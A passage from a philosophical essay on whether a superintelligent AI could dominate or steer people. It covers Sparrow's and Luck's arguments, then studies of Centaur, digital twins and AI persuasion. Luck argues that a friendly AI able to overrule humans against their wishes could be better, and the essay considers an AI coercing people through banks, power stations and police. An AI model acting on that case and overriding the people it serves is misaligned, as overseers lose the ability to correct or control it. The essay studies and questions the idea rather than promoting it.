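Sparrow considers whether a friendly AI could avoid this by listening to people and doing what they asked. He answers that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can contest what it does and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt. He thinks the AI would have to be unable to act against our interests, not just certain never to want to harm us, and he doubts anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

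Luck replies that the same reasoning would show that we should not want God to exist. He finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well. For instance, God's goodness does not give us control over what God does, and we could not overthrow God. Someone who hopes God exists should therefore look for a mistake in the argument, and Luck finds it in the assumption that we should want to be as free as possible.

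Luck imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly AI that could stop the humans would be better than one that could never act against their wishes. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because children could not otherwise get the care they need. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while leaving room for someone to interfere when interference is right.

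Luck's example shows that domination might sometimes be worth accepting, but not that an AI would be the right kind of master, and Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly one would be. He also acknowledges that the comparison with parents is imperfect, since adults are not vulnerable in the way that children are. Parental power also normally ends when the child grows up, and courts can remove it earlier. More importantly for Hartshorne's argument, Luck denies only that domination by a friendly superintelligence would have to be bad, not that it would happen.

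Process theists have a different reply to Luck's challenge. They can want God to exist and still want not to be dominated, because the God that Griffin described cannot overrule anyone's choices. Someone defending a superintelligence can't use that reply, because an AI that controlled the banks, the power stations and the police would have several ways to coerce people.

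## How well AI predicts and shifts human choices

An AI that cannot coerce people could still control them if it could predict their choices accurately or change their minds reliably. Prediction would help the AI choose the circumstances in which people decide, though it does not determine their choices by itself. In the example of Jessica and the grant, the AI could come close to determining her answer only if it found circumstances in which she was almost certain to accept or almost certain to refuse.

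### Predicting the next choice

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choices in general. They built Centaur by further training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training data, then had Centaur predict each of these people's choices from the instructions, what the person had seen and their earlier choices.

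A model that gives probability p to the choice a person then makes scores −ln p. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always gave two options 50 per cent each would score 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the language model without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of e^−0.44, or about 64 per cent, so Centaur typically gave about a third of the probability to choices the person did not make.

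Several critics deny that Centaur explains anything about the mind. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Someone who only wanted to control people might not need an explanation, since sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides, but they couldn't have used those tables to predict the effect of building a sea wall.

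Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argued that Centaur does not properly understand an experiment's instructions, because it still predicted well without them. This objection matters more for control, because if Centaur merely continued a pattern in someone's past choices, it could not predict what that person would do in different circumstances.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by training smaller models on the same data and hiding parts of the record in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with vague placeholders, the models did worse than guessing. Liu and Ding were right that the instructions add little, but the models do use the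 circumstances in which people choose.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size could predict new participants' choices in familiar experiments as well as Centaur did. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models remained clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models they trained on human choices beat the best model without that training. An AI that tried to steer people by changing their circumstances would often have to predict what they would do in situations unlike any in its records, where present models are least reliable.

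### Digital twins

Researchers make a digital twin by giving a language model a lot of information about one person and having it answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and scored about 85 per cent.

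That figure is relative to how consistently people answered the survey themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that people changed some of their answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, and that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached about 70 per cent.

Another team made digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives these twins' accuracy as 71.7 per cent, which is about 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which the people matched their own answers when asked twice. The people's own accuracy was therefore about 82 per cent (71.7 ÷ 0.877).

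Predictions of a person's answers can be right more often than the person gives the same answer twice. Researchers often treat this consistency as a ceiling on predictive accuracy, because someone who knows only a person's settled opinions cannot foresee which answers the person will change. But suppose Anna answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, independently each time. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. Someone who always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, which is 118 per cent of her consistency. Someone who also knew that she says no whenever she has slept badly might do better.

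Peng, Gui and colleagues ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). In 19 new studies, 1,784 people from the 500-question project and their digital twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
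|---|---|---|
| answers to over 500 questions | 74.8 per cent | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 per cent | 0.15 |
| nothing | 73.4 per cent | 0.08 |
| random answers, with no model | 62.9 per cent | 0.00 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is 83 per cent accurate. Since random answers score 62.9 per cent, the full twins closed only about a third of the gap between random answers and perfect ones. The difference in accuracy between twins given 500 answers and twins given 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

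The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too, and it would be 1 for perfect twins. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence. At 0.20, adjusting predictions in the best possible way using each twin's answer makes the typical error only 2 per cent smaller than predicting the average answer for everybody, because √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98.

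Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure just by predicting that a person approves of honesty more than of tax fraud, as nearly everyone does. To steer a particular person, an AI would need to predict how that person differs from others, which is what Peng and colleagues measured. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), whose lead author also led the work on Centaur, similarly finds that giving a model information about a participant does not improve its predictions of that person's behavior.

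### Why averages are easier

A person's answer may differ from the average because of who they are or what kind of day they have had. In a large group, most of these differences cancel out. If answers on a scale from 1 to 7 typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, the average answer of 400 people will typically be off by only 1.5 ÷ √400 = 0.075 points. Someone who predicts an average of 4.2 can be almost exactly right about the group and still miss about half of the individual answers by more than a point. For the same reason, the result of the steered election was nearly certain even though each individual vote was uncertain.

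Centaur is also better at describing a population than a person. In one learning task, some people plan ahead and others tend to repeat whichever choice was just rewarded. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices in this task, it produced both patterns and mixtures of them, much as a group of people would.

But errors in the same direction do not cancel out. The average answer from Peng and colleagues' twins differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale in the example. Making more twins would not have reduced that error. The researchers calculate that the twins estimated the average about as well as a survey of ten people would.

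The earlier 500-question twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that researchers had found in the people themselves. An experimental effect is a difference between what people do in one situation and in another, like the difference between telephoning Jessica and taking her to lunch. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to choose other people's circumstances, because a planner who is wrong about half of these differences will often choose the wrong situation, even when the aim is only to move an average.

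### Changing minds in conversation

AI systems have had more success at shifting opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

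GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than when people only read a 200-word message it had written. Part of this may be because the model can reply to whatever the person says, but a conversation also gives it room for more arguments.

Giving the models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, sex and politics, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. The number of factual claims in a conversation was much more closely related to how far people changed their opinions. At present, then, an AI persuades mostly by giving many people a lot of arguments, rather than by working out what would move a particular person.

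In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers did not tell these people whether they were typing to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the conversations were about British policy, and the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

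| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which issues to argue about, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from speed and volume rather than a better understanding of the people it was talking to.

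An average shift of about 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that half moved by 26 and the rest not at all. Among people who initially opposed the position argued to them, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. Some of the other 52 per cent in the AI group may have moved towards the position without supporting it. A few of those who switched might have done so anyway, because people often change their answers when asked twice.

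In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7p. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

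### Months later

Most of the effect on opinion faded. A month after the conversations in the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed the people who had discussed policy in the comparison with human experts, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

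The AI influenced people in all of these experiments but did not determine anyone's opinion or donation. About half of the people who opposed its position still did not support it after hearing its whole case.

Even so, a lasting shift of two points could matter in a close vote, as it did in the example of 1,000 independent voters. The experiments do not show that an AI could change the result of an election, because a rating of agreement is not a probability of voting a certain way, and a real campaign would face opponents who might have an equally persuasive AI. The campaign would also have to get people to listen. Participants in the 2026 study were paid volunteers, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would willingly spend with a canvasser. But a campaign could talk to the same person many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still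 need to find out whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Unpredictable and undetermined

The choices that Centaur failed to predict are not evidence of libertarian freedom. A computer program can produce digits that look random to anyone who does not know its starting number, although the program determines every digit. Similarly, a headache or a noise in the corridor that no one recorded may have caused a participant's unexpected choice. The data behind Centaur did not include the participants' ages or personality traits, which Binz and colleagues hope to add. Oh and Gobet found that their models' scores clustered as if they had reached a limit, but they point out that the limit may come from the training method and not from the people.

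Successful prediction would not show that choices are determined either. Anna's friends may be certain that she will not steal from the café's tip jar, and be right every day for years, even if she could have done it. An AI with a 3 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 10,000 predictions about someone all right (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). No finite run of successes could rule out a small enough chance that the person would do something else.

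The results are also weak evidence about how persuasive or accurate future systems could be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so developers may find quicker ways to make a model persuasive than making it bigger. These experiments did not show a limit to how far anyone can shift people's opinions, though there may be one.

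Predictions may improve with more data about each person. The people in the 500-question project spent about two and a half hours answering questions, and Centaur's data doesn't link the same person's choices across experiments. An AI assistant that someone consulted every day for ten years would have a record of that person's choices in thousands of different situations. None of these studies tested how well an AI could predict someone from such a record.
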